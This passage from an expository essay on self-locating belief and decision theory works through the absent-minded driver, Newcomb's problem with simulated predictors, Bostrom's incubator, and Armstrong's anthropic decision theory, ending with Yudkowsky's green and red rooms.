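and chooses to drive on with probability 0.53. He expects about 1.67 from this at the junction, but from the bar it was worth only 1.28. A causal halfer departs from the plan in the other direction. His credence in the first junction is 2/3, so leaving looks worth 1/3 × 4, or 4/3, and driving on looks worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1, or 5/3. He would rather drive on for certain.

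Causal thirders and evidential halfers, who accepted the same bets in Sleeping Beauty, are also the ones who agree with the plan here, but they no longer make the same calculation. The causal thirder looks for a small change that would help, so in the button case he may stay with green. The evidential halfer compares whole policies and would find the best one, but he has this advantage only within a single information set. Suppose the woman wakes in a white room on one day and a black room on the other, and treats her choices in the two rooms as unconnected. If she expects to press green in the other room, switching to red in this one loses her a dollar on either theory.

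Halfing causes a problem here too. Before learning which junction he is at, Schwarz's halfer has 2/3 credence in journeys that pass the first exit, and he splits it equally between the two junctions. He therefore gives 1/3 to being at the first junction and driving on, and the 1/3 left over to being there and leaving. When he learns that he is at the first junction, he rules out the second and rescales these credences to 1/2 each, although he is about to toss a coin with a known 2/3 chance of sending him on. The Lewisian has the same problem with Monday's coin. A double halfer avoids it by returning to 2/3 when he learns where he is. Tewolde and colleagues pair evidential theory with a generalised form of double halfing. Schwarz returned to the driver in *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015) and found that the solution depends on both the credence rule and the decision theory.

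### What memory is worth, and how hard it is to do without

A driver who could tell the junctions apart would get home every time and earn 4. Without memory, he earns 1, or an average of 4/3 if he has a coin. Memory is therefore worth 3 to him without a coin and 8/3 with one, so the coin recovers only a ninth of what he loses by forgetting.

A player can also need memory to keep her opponent guessing. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a footballer who chooses a side for her penalty before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will jump that way. If she tosses a fair coin each time, her choices match only half the time, and she would do better against an undecided goalkeeper by always picking left, but he would then jump left. The game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning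 that whatever strategies the two players use, at least one of them would do better by changing. It would have one if she could toss a single coin and remember the result until she kicked.

Forgetting also makes planning harder. For one player who remembers everything, an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows manageably with the problem's size. With imperfect recall, deciding whether any policy can reach a given expected payoff is NP-complete at high precision, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* explains the difficulty by proving that these problems are equivalent to maximising a polynomial in several sets of probabilities. The driver's polynomial, $4p-3p^2$, has one peak, but a longer problem's polynomial can have a great many, and a planner who finds one may not know whether another is higher.

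Policies that pass the causal test are easier to find, because a planner can start with any policy and keep adjusting it in the direction that raises its expected payoff. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time if a modest error is allowed. At much finer precision the problem is probably hard as well, and Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding the best policy that passes is NP-hard. They also found that policies that pass the evidential test with double halfing can be hard to compute. An evidential agent has to compare all the rules she might follow throughout an information set, which is itself hard when she has many acts to choose from. If the number of acts at each information set is limited, a polynomial-time method can find these policies too, again with a modest error.

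These results matter to people who build forgetful agents on purpose. The first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker planned using a simplified version of the game in which they forgot unimportant details of earlier play. This left more computing power for analyzing the current hand in detail. A driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without storing information about the driver. Developers may also test an AI agent in a simulation and later deploy it without any record of what it did there.

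*Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that the ex ante view suits AI agents and teams. A team can agree on its instructions before its members separate, and a designer can fix a program's policy before anyone runs it. In both cases someone can plan in advance, as the driver does in the bar, and can make sure that every later choice follows the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also thought it obvious that a driver who could commit to a plan should commit to the best one. Their puzzle was about a driver who is free to reconsider at the junction, and a designer can avoid it by not giving the program that freedom. The designer still has to find the best plan, and in a large problem may have to settle for one that only passes the causal test.

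## A predictor that may be running a copy of the agent

Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver may reach several decision points and can't tell which one they are at. In Newcomb's problem, the agent seems to choose only once, after a predictor has predicted her choice. But if the predictor did this by running a copy of her, the copy also made a choice, and she can't tell whether she is the copy or the original.

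### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem now named after him, and Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. A woman sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is nearly always right has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

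Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is in it. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the other box adds $1,000 either way. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that evidential theory favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

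The ex ante optimal policy is to take one box, at least if the planner counts what her policy indicates about the prediction. A planner who counts only her policy's effects may disagree. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, she can't influence the prediction by making a commitment as an adult.

### The chooser as a simulation

Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) defends taking one box without supposing that the choice affects the past. A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an even number of letters. To predict her reliably, the predictor would therefore need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of her. But then she might be the simulation, in which case her choice affects the contents of the real box by ordinary causation.

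Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is the real chooser or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box loses her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. On causal theory, the advantage of taking one box is

$$\tfrac12\times 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\times 1{,}000=499{,}500$$

She would still take one box if she gave the simulation a credence of only 1%, because anything above 1/1001 is enough.

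The argument assumes that the simulated woman wants the real one to be rich. The simulation will probably end soon after she chooses, so if she cares only about herself, the contents of the real box don't matter to her. She should then choose as if she were real, and causal theory again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care about the real woman, since she thinks almost exactly like her and never knows that she isn't the real one. He adds that someone who cared so narrowly about herself would have little reason to care about her own future self, who also differs from her a little.

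### A predictor who tosses a coin

If the predictor always runs one simulation, there are always two choosers, so halfing and thirding agree. Cooper and colleagues describe a less accurate predictor for which halfing and thirding differ. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, he has a 50% chance of filling the opaque box. If it lands Tails, he simulates the woman and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Someone who takes one box finds the million 75% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who takes both.

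This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one chooser after Heads and two after Tails. Halfing gives Heads a credence of 1/2 and splits the rest equally between the two Tails choosers, so the woman's credence that she is the simulation is 1/4. Thirding makes it 1/3. Because the transparent box holds only $1,000, a causal theorist takes one box under either rule.

The rules lead to different choices if the transparent box holds $400,000. Taking one box is still the better policy in advance, since it is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. A causal theorist who is already choosing compares the following gains and losses:

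| Position | Halfing | Thirding | Effect of taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$400,000 |
| Real, after Tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | −$400,000 |
| Simulated, after Tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |
| Expected gain | −$50,000 | +$66,667 | |

The causal thirder takes one box, as she would have planned, and the causal halfer takes both. More generally, the ex ante optimal policy is to take one box if the visible sum is below $500,000. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer follow this policy. The causal halfer switches to taking both boxes too early, at $333,333. The evidential thirder switches too late, at $666,667, because she counts the simulation twice, as she did with Beauty's Tuesday.

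The causal halfer's answer also depends on how the predictor comes to be wrong. Suppose that he always runs an accurate simulation, but a careless assistant fills the box wrongly a quarter of the time. The chances of finding the million are still 75% and 25%. There are now two choosers for certain, so both rules give a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, and the simulation's choice of one box is worth $500,000 to the real woman because it raises the chance of a full box by half. With $400,000 in the transparent box, taking one box has an expected gain of

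$$\tfrac12\times 500{,}000-\tfrac12\times 400{,}000=50{,}000$$

The causal halfer now takes one box, although the link between her choice and the money is the same as before. A causal thirder takes one box in both versions. A halfer can reply that her view doesn't commit her to treating the versions alike, since they contain different numbers of choosers. But she then needs to know how the predictor works before she can choose.

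### Several simulations

A predictor might also run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal works through the case of three, with $1,000 in the transparent box again. If each chooser takes one box with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected winnings are

$$1{,}000{,}000\,(3p^2-2p^3)+1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983. It is worth only eight cents more than always taking one box, but it shows that the simulations and the real woman can benefit from making different choices from each other. A causal thirder who expects to follow this policy has no reason to depart from it. She assigns probability 3/4 to being a simulation, but if she is one, her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree.

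Always taking both boxes also passes the causal test, as always pressing green did in the button case. If she expects the other simulations to take both boxes, her own choice can't produce a majority for one box, so she might as well take the extra $1,000 in case she is real.

### How far simulations can stand in for a predictor

Cooper and colleagues ask which other problems causal theorists can treat this way. They use a dependence function to describe the link between the agent and a predictor, or anyone else who resembles her. For each policy the agent might follow, the function gives the probabilities of the other party's acts. For the 75% predictor, the probability of a full box is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12p$, and for the majority of three it is $3p^2-2p^3$.

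They prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce a dependence exactly if and only if the probability of each of the other party's acts can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts. A causal thirder accepts the same policies under every exact model of a given dependence, and those policies always include the best one.

Some simple polynomials fail the condition. For example, a predictor who fills the box with probability $4p(1-p)$ always fills it for someone who decides by a fair coin, and never for someone who always takes both boxes. No fixed number of simulations can produce this behaviour, because a coin-tosser's simulations might all take both boxes, and the predictor then couldn't tell the coin-tosser from someone who always takes both.

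Continuous dependence functions that can't be modelled exactly can be approximated by having the predictor run many simulations and treat the proportion that take one box as if it were $p$. As the number of simulations grows, the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original. However, this doesn't show that the best policies are the only ones a causal thirder could accept. Approximations can be chosen with many tiny wiggles, each of which creates a new policy that passes the causal test, so that a bad policy is also the limit of policies that pass. The best policies have the advantage that some sequence of passing policies approaches them whichever approximations one uses.

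If the dependence function is differentiable, the agent doesn't need to approximate all of it. For the causal test, her beliefs need only capture how the other party would respond to small departures from the policy she expects to follow. This leads to the paper's most general credence rule, "Generalised Generalised Thirding". Let $E[\#(s)]$ be the expected number of times that someone reaches decision point $s$, and let $j(s)$ be whoever chooses there. The agent's credence that she is at $s$ is

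$$Cr(s)=\frac{\rho_{j(s)}\,E[\#(s)]}{\sum_t \rho_{j(t)}\,E[\#(t)]}$$

The weight $\rho_j$ must be large enough to account for how strongly $j$'s behaviour responds to small changes in her policy. The rule also specifies the effect her act would have if she were $j$, which may be only to make $j$ more likely to act in a certain way. For exact copies with equal weights, the rule reduces to ordinary thirding. The best policy passes the causal test with any permitted weights.

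The main example in the paper is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates and loses 2 if she herself cooperates. Researchers wake Theodora twice and give her a drug in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. If she would cooperate with probability $p$ when unaffected, she thinks Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability $\sqrt{0.8p+0.1}$. The square root rules out an exact model, but the general rule still applies.

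Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate whenever the medicine leaves her free to choose. If she expects to do so and uses a weight of one for each twin, she has a credence of 2/3 in being at one of Theodora's wakings and 1/3 in being her medicated self. Cooperating then looks better by

$$\tfrac23\times 1.2-\tfrac13\times 1.6\approx 0.27$$

But Dorothea could equally well give Theodora a weight of two. Her credence in being at one of Theodora's wakings would then be 4/5, each act there would have half the effect, and cooperating would look better by 0.16. The recommendation is the same, but Dorothea has no single correct credence that she is Theodora, because the figure depends partly on a choice of units. Beauty's 1/3, by contrast, was supposed to answer a question about where she is.

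### Where no beliefs will help

The results require a continuous dependence function, which rules out a predictor who fills the box only for someone certain to take one box, not for someone who would do so with probability 0.999999. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a discontinuous dependence, the only best policy fails the causal test under every credence rule that meets two modest requirements. The first is that an agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of herself if one may exist, and assume that her act there makes the copy more likely to do the same. The second is that she must give no credence to positions that nobody could reach under her policy.

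Different choosers must also randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two closed boxes, or pay nothing and take neither. The predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If she and the simulation flip independent coins to choose a box, she picks the right one half the time and gains 50 cents on average, so she should choose at random. If her coin always lands the same way as the simulation's, she always picks the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither.

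A causal theorist can't settle on that policy. If she expects the simulation to take neither box, then as the real agent she can pay $1 for an even chance of $3. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent takes neither box. So any credence that she is real is enough to make her buy a box. Expecting some other policy doesn't help, because the real agent always has a box worth buying.

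### A prediction with nobody in it

Many predictors would not need to simulate anyone. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, if people in different groups tend to choose differently. The chooser doesn't know what he uses, but she knows that she is not an entry in a membership list. Neal argues that she should take both boxes.

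He supports this with an "impersonal" version in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box or nobody's, depending on what most people in the population would choose. Each person's choice is still evidence about the majority, so evidential theory can favour taking one box. But among people who face the same prediction, those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. The usual taunt that people who take one box end up richer therefore doesn't apply here.

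Neal argues that only a simulation could achieve about 99.99% accuracy, because a person's choice may depend on a passing memory or a broken pencil. He also assumes that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. If it had no experiences, a woman who knows she is conscious would know that she isn't the simulation, and he would treat the case like prediction from membership lists. By his standards, a 75% predictor is the kind least likely to need a simulation. The coin and the simulated woman are one way to get that accuracy, but a chooser who knows only the accuracy has no particular reason to think the predictor uses them.

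Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation. Perhaps she should decide whether something is a possible self only by how it behaves, and a prediction that is sure to match her act behaves like an exact copy of her. This idea has some appeal when the predictor works through her reasoning step by step, but much less when he bases his prediction on her bowling score, which was fixed before she began to reason and would be the same if she reasoned differently.

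Extending the idea to every correlation would also remove the difference between causal and evidential theory. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A causal theorist says that someone with the taste may as well smoke. But if she had to give some credence to being whatever determines her genes, because it correlates with her choice, she would have a "causal" reason to abstain. The general credence rule takes the dependence function as given, whether it comes from a simulation, a family resemblance or a gene, so it doesn't settle which correlations to treat this way. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist has an independent reason to take one box if she thinks someone may really be simulating her. Otherwise, her credence in being the prediction rests only on the evidential link that she had declined to act on.

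## A coin that decides how many copies are made

In some cases, a coin toss determines how many people there are. The simplest is Nick Bostrom's incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands Heads or two identical people if it lands Tails. Each person wakes in a closed room, and the rooms look the same from inside. Each knows how the machine works but can't tell whether anyone else was created.

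The numbers match those in Sleeping Beauty, but nobody takes a drug or wakes twice, and there is no equivalent of the Sunday before Beauty is put to sleep. Lewis could say that Beauty knew all along that she would wake, but a person in the incubator can say only that somebody was sure to wake.

Duplicating Beauty, which Builes compared with the original problem, lies between the two cases. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, wakes on Monday and goes free. Researchers toss a coin that night, and if it lands Tails, they build a perfect duplicate of her, who wakes on Tuesday with the same memories. This case has an earlier self, but any second waking happens to someone else.

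### The pull towards 1/3

Kierland and Monton observed that many people who answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty feel compelled to give the same answer in Duplicating Beauty. Elga's argument seems to apply there too. By his reasoning about Dr. Evil, the original and the duplicate are equally likely after Tails, and the coin is still untossed on Monday, so each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. Kierland and Monton favoured 1/2 in Duplicating Beauty, for reasons of accuracy like those Builes gave, but had no conclusive reason to prefer either answer in Sleeping Beauty.

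The answer 1/3 becomes harder to accept as the number of duplicates grows. If Tails leads to $N$ duplicates, a thirder's credence in Heads is $1/(N+2)$, which is 1/11 for nine duplicates and about one in a million for a million. The same problem arises without a coin. Suppose Beauty thinks there is a 50% chance that Mars once had life, and a laboratory will make a million duplicates of her if it did. On the thirder's view, she should be almost certain when she wakes that Mars once had life, although she has learned nothing about Mars.

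Bostrom's best-known example of this problem is the Presumptuous Philosopher. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes it with two theories of the universe. One implies a trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion, and the physical evidence so far favours neither. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher announces that the larger universe is almost certainly real. As a thirder, he will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Even if the experiment gave a result a million times more likely in the smaller universe, he would favour the larger one by a million trillion to one.

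Armstrong points out that the philosopher reaches this conclusion only if the larger universe contains correspondingly more philosophers like him. If each universe contained exactly one person in his position, he would think the two theories equally likely, regardless of how many other observers each contained.

Halfers avoid the philosopher's conclusion, but some of them face the opposite problem. Suppose the incubator always fills room 1 and uses room 2 only after Tails. A Lewisian halfer who learns that she is in room 1 raises her credence in Heads to 2/3, and so favours the smaller population. The Doomsday argument uses similar reasoning about the human species. We know roughly how many people have lived before us, and our place in history would be more typical if few people were still to come. On this reasoning, early extinction is more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests. Thirding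 removes this effect, just as it brings Beauty's credence in Heads back to 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday.

### Copies as separate players

One defence of thirding distinguishes the original problem from Duplicating Beauty by their structure as games. In the original problem, Beauty is absent-minded in the same sense as the driver, because after Tails she wakes twice in the same information set. In Duplicating Beauty no one wakes twice, and the original's waking and the duplicate's can't be in the same information set, because an information set belongs to a single player by definition.

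To draw the game correctly, we can call the two women Ann and Bea and allow two possible beginnings. Either Ann went to sleep on Sunday and Bea is the possible duplicate, or the reverse. When Ann wakes, it may be Monday after Heads or Monday after Tails, with Ann as the original, or Tuesday after Tails, with Ann as the duplicate. The last possibility follows from a different beginning than the other two. The game has imperfect recall because Ann has lost track of how it began, but she never passes through two points in the same history that she can't tell apart.

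Thirding and halfing therefore agree about this game once someone has assigned probabilities to its histories, but choosing those probabilities is difficult. If Ann's three possibilities have equal weight, her credence in Heads is 1/3. If Monday after Heads has twice the weight of each of the others, her credence in Heads is 1/2. She could also give 1/3 to each Monday possibility and divide the last 1/3 among all the duplicates she might be. Her credence in Heads would then stay at 1/3 however many duplicates the researchers made, so a thirder about Sleeping Beauty needn't accept the runaway conclusion.

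But suppose there are a million duplicates after Tails and Ann learns that the coin landed Tails. With these weights, she gives herself an even chance of being the original, although a million other women have exactly the same memories. Elga's argument about Dr. Evil was meant to rule this out. A defender can reply that Elga compared positions within one world, whereas Ann's positions are in different ones. But these worlds differ only in which woman is called Ann, and it is hard to see why that should make her so confident that she is the original. The incubator case has no original whose share could be held fixed.

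### Deciding without a credence

Armstrong tries to work out what copies should do without deciding what they should believe. Since neither bets nor long-run frequencies determine the credence, he concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. His anthropic decision theory starts from what both sides accept: the coin's ordinary probability, the agent's preferences, the fact that her copies are identical, and the usual rule of maximising expected utility.

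His main example is a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. Everyone who wakes can buy one at price $x$, and the question is how high a price they should accept. Suppose first that Beauty is in the original experiment and wants to raise money for a cause, so she doesn't care which waking earns it.

Armstrong's principle of *anthropic diachronic consistency* allows an agent to commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self will have forgotten the commitment or have different preferences. She might leave money in escrow, make a public promise or resolve to be consistent. Without this consistency, someone who could predict her changes of mind might sell her something and later buy it back for less. Beauty can make a commitment on Sunday that binds her on Monday and Tuesday, but she can't make one on Monday that binds her on Tuesday, because the drug will make her forget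 it.

On Sunday, she expects to buy one losing ticket after Heads or two winning tickets after Tails. The policy of buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

She therefore commits to buying below 2/3. So does a Beauty who cares about the welfare of all her copies and adds it up. If she instead takes the average welfare of the copies that exist, the two Tails gains count as one, and the policy is worth

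$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$$

She then buys only at prices below 50p. At 60p, the policy of buying is worth 10p if she adds the copies' payoffs and −10p if she averages them. A Beauty who adds therefore bets like a thirder and one who averages bets like a halfer, but neither calculation uses a credence on waking.

In an earlier version, *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011), Armstrong required only that an agent never pay to change the decision of another version of herself with the same knowledge and preferences. A reader objected that Beauty has different information once she wakes, so she might reasonably decide differently. The reader suggested applying the principle to a rule that specifies a decision for each possible state of information. This would cover Beauty's Sunday commitment, since on Sunday she can decide what to do when she wakes without knowing the day.

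The people in the incubator did not exist on Sunday, so they could not commit themselves then. Armstrong extends his argument to them with a principle he calls *irrelevant outside details*, under which identical agents who face the same choices, with the same probabilities and consequences, should decide alike, however their situations arose. A person in the incubator should therefore buy at the same prices as if an earlier woman had gone to sleep and been copied into the rooms. To support this, Armstrong imagines giving Beauty a second drug that erases her memories of everything before Monday but leaves her preferences and reasoning intact. Someone then offers to sell her those memories back just while she makes her decision. He thinks she would have no reason to buy them. In 2011, he noted that some readers might reject a similar principle because it assumes that adding another copy changes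 nothing.

For an averager, the price also depends on who else she cares about. If the world contains $M$ other people whose welfare she includes in the average, her highest price is

$$\frac{2+2M}{4+3M}$$

The averager's break-even price is 1/2 if there are no other people, about 0.65 if there are ten, and close to 2/3 if there are many. In a large population, two winning copies raise the average by nearly twice as much as one, so the averager behaves almost like an adder. Armstrong compares this with the self-sampling assumption, under which probabilities shift in a similar way depending on which observers one counts.

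The argument so far requires identical copies. To extend it, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents might make. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, they both defect, which makes the belief false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility on that assumption.

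For example, suppose each copy has an even chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. At a price of 60p, both copies buy, so they can safely assume that they will choose alike. At 69p, a copy who made that assumption would buy if it liked the colour and refuse if it didn't, so making the assumption does not always make it true. When several linkings are possible, agents with different interests may disagree about which to use, since each may prefer a different division of the gains. Armstrong doesn't explain how they should choose. He presents the theory as a version of updateless decision theory for cases like these.

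### A copy who cares only for herself

Commitment doesn't help selfish copies, because each wants the money for itself. In the incubator, they also have no earlier self who could have committed for them. Armstrong therefore needs a third principle, *irrelevant inside details*. Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in two problems if both have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for each agent under each of those decisions.

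In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) uses an early form of this principle to argue that a selfish copy should pay no more than 1/2. If she buys the ticket, she loses $x$ after Heads and gains $1-x$ after Tails, whatever happens to anyone else. An averager gets the same utilities, so both should buy at the same prices. A causal theorist may object that treating the copies' decisions as linked assumes an evidential approach. Armstrong answers that selfish agents would benefit if they all followed the principle, so they would want everyone to adopt it.

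Beluga, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued for 2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Suppose each of two cells contains a gnome before the incubator tosses its coin. The incubator creates a person in each cell after Tails but in only one after Heads, and neither gnome knows in advance which cell that would be. A gnome that sees a person in its cell adopts that person's goals and advises her about the ticket. Like Pittard's visitor who finds Beauty awake, the gnome raises its credence in Tails to 2/3 by ordinary conditioning. It should therefore advise a selfish person to pay up to 2/3, and Beluga sees no reason for her to ignore the advice.

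The gnome can't always use this credence, however. If it served people who add up everyone's winnings, and also counted the other gnome's identical advice, it would recommend paying up to 4/5. For people who average the winnings, it would recommend up to 2/3. Each price is higher than the same people would have chosen before the toss, because the calculation leaves out the outcome in which the gnome's own cell is empty and the person next door loses her money. A gnome serving either group would care about that outcome. A gnome that serves only the selfish person in its own cell has nothing at stake if the cell is empty, so it can ignore that outcome without changing the best price.

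The later version of Armstrong's theory allows either price, depending on what selfishness means. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that each is equally likely to be the one created after Heads. If Beauty is "physically" selfish, she cares only about Beauty, so a world containing only Snow White has no value to her. If she is "psychologically" selfish, she cares about whichever of them exists after Heads, but still only about herself after Tails. The effects of buying the ticket are then as follows:

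| World | Probability | Adding | Averaging | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ | $-x$ | $-x$ |
| Heads, only Snow White | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ | 0 | $-x$ |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | $2-2x$ | $1-x$ | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The physically selfish Beauty assigns buying half the utility that an adder does, so both buy at any price below 2/3. The psychologically selfish Beauty has the same utilities as an averager. The difference between the two selfish Beauties depends on the world that contains only Snow White.

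Beluga also argued for 1/2 in the comments on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. An egoist might say that she shares no past with the person who would have been in her cell if the coin had landed differently, so that person is no more *her* than the person next door is. She cares only about her money in the actual world, so she sees no reason to favor one possible occupant of the cell, and she decides as an averager would.

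Another commenter found it strange that someone with this view would raise her price from 1/2 to 2/3 on learning which cell she was in. If she is told she is in cell B, she stops caring about the world in which only cell C is occupied. Among the remaining worlds, Tails is twice as likely as Heads. The same would happen if she were told cell C, so she can predict the change before she learns her cell, as the halfer looking at coloured paper can. A halfer who regards herself as a random draw from the people in her world avoids this problem, because learning her cell doesn't change her credence.

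Armstrong acknowledged a similar problem in 2011, after a question from Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum. Suppose the incubator always fills room 1, and a selfish person considers agreeing to pay £$x$, if she turns out to be in room 1, for a ticket that pays £1 on *Heads*. Before she knows her room, she expects to gain $1-x$ after Heads. After Tails, she has an even chance of being in room 2 and not having to pay, so she expects to lose only $x/2$. She would therefore like to commit to buying at any price below 2/3. Once she learns that she is in room 1, her expected loss after Tails rises to $x$, and she wants to buy only below 1/2. These prices match the credences in Heads of a Lewisian (2/3) and a double halfer (1/2) who learn that it is Monday. Armstrong's explanation is that learning her room changes what she values as well as what she knows. He conceded that someone might exploit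 her if she didn't keep to the commitment.

Dai raised a more serious objection with a case that involves no copying. Someone tosses a coin and tells 99 out of 100 people how it landed, but tells the other person the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on Heads. But suppose a selfish person hears "heads" and decides as if she were averaging over everyone who might be her. If the ticket's price is $x$ dollars, the 99 people who hear "heads" after Heads gain $1-x$ on average, and the one person who hears it after Tails loses $x$. She gives these two results equal weight, so she would pay only 50 cents, the same as if she had heard nothing.

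Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives the correct price of 99 cents. Dai answered that Armstrong's treatment of room 1 had included only the people who might still be the agent, and that the same restriction gives 50 cents here. Armstrong tentatively replied that such an average must also account for how much more likely the message is after Heads. That restores the 99-cent price, because each of the 100 people had a 99% chance of hearing "heads" if the coin landed Heads and a 1% chance otherwise.

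A thirder will want to treat the incubator the same way, since twice as many people wake there after Tails. But in Dai's case, all 100 people exist whichever way the coin lands, so each has a definite chance of hearing the message. A defender of 1/2 can deny that anyone in the incubator had a definite chance of being created. The physically selfish Beauty's calculation assumes such a chance, because it treats her as a particular person who might not have existed.

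### Whether the credence still matters

Armstrong also applies his theory to the Presumptuous Philosopher. If the philosopher adds up everyone's welfare, he should accept a bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, because every philosopher like him will make the same bet and the total winnings in the larger universe will be a trillion trillion times as large. The odds reflect the amount at stake and needn't mean he is nearly certain that the larger universe exists. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher would bet only at even odds, but by his own table this is true only of a psychologically selfish one. A physically selfish philosopher has no stake in the many possible small universes that contain someone else in his place, so he would also accept the extreme odds. Beluga admitted that the Presumptuous Philosopher could be used against betting like a thirder for selfish reasons,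 but didn't think the objection was strong.

Armstrong explains the Doomsday argument by averaging. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving a coming danger, and that there will be a trillion people in total if it does and 100 billion if it doesn't. An averager can choose between a ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands Heads. A pound raises the average ten times as much in the smaller population, where only the coin ticket can pay out, so the coin ticket is worth 5.5 times as much to her. She seems to be betting on extinction, although she thinks both tickets are equally likely to pay.

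Thirding gives no credences when the expected number of observers is infinite, because the denominator of its formula is then infinite too. Armstrong's agents can still choose in such cases if their utilities are bounded.

These examples support his claim that agents can often choose well without first settling the credence. But they have to know how they value their copies, and most people have never had to decide whether to add or average the welfare of people exactly like them. The answer is fairly clear for someone who cares about a shared cause. It is least clear for a selfish agent such as Conitzer's chocolate-eating Beauty, whose choice was supposed to follow directly from her credence. On Armstrong's theory, her choice depends on whether she cares about someone who might have existed in her place, which is hardly easier to decide than the question about the coin.

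Armstrong accepts much of this. He doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, and thinks we should work out what counts as the same person from an agent's preferences, not the other way round. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

Moving the dispute to values has the advantage that an adder and an averager can pay different prices for the same ticket without either being mistaken, whereas a thirder and a halfer with the same evidence seem to disagree about a fact. But even with nothing to buy, someone in the incubator may wonder how surprised she should be to find the next room empty. Armstrong argues that our sense of what to expect evolved in a world without copying, so we shouldn't expect it to guide us here. That is a reason to distrust both sides' intuitions, but it doesn't show that her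 question has no answer.

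## Copies in green and red rooms, and promises made beforehand

In the incubator, people can disagree about how likely each result of the coin toss is and about how much their copies matter to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the LessWrong forum, devised a case in 2009 that leaves less room for either disagreement. There are always twenty copies, and each cares about all twenty equally. Even so, the plan they would make beforehand can conflict with what they want to do after they wake.

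### Twenty copies and one offer

Researchers make 20 copies of a woman and put each one in a closed room. If a coin lands Heads, 18 of the rooms are green and 2 are red. If it lands Tails, 2 are green and 18 are red. The researchers then offer a deal to every copy in a green room. If all of them accept, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. Otherwise nothing happens.

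| Coin | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 | 2 | 18 − 6 = +12 |
| Tails | 2 | 18 | 2 − 54 = −52 |

The evening before, the woman thinks Heads and Tails equally likely, so she values a policy of accepting at

$$\tfrac12\times 12-\tfrac12\times 52=-20$$

and wants her copies to refuse. Then she wakes in a green room. There are nine times as many green rooms after Heads as after Tails, so a thirder now has a credence of 90% in Heads. If she also assumes that the other copies in green rooms will choose as she does, accepting is worth

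$$0.9\times 12-0.1\times 52=+5.6$$

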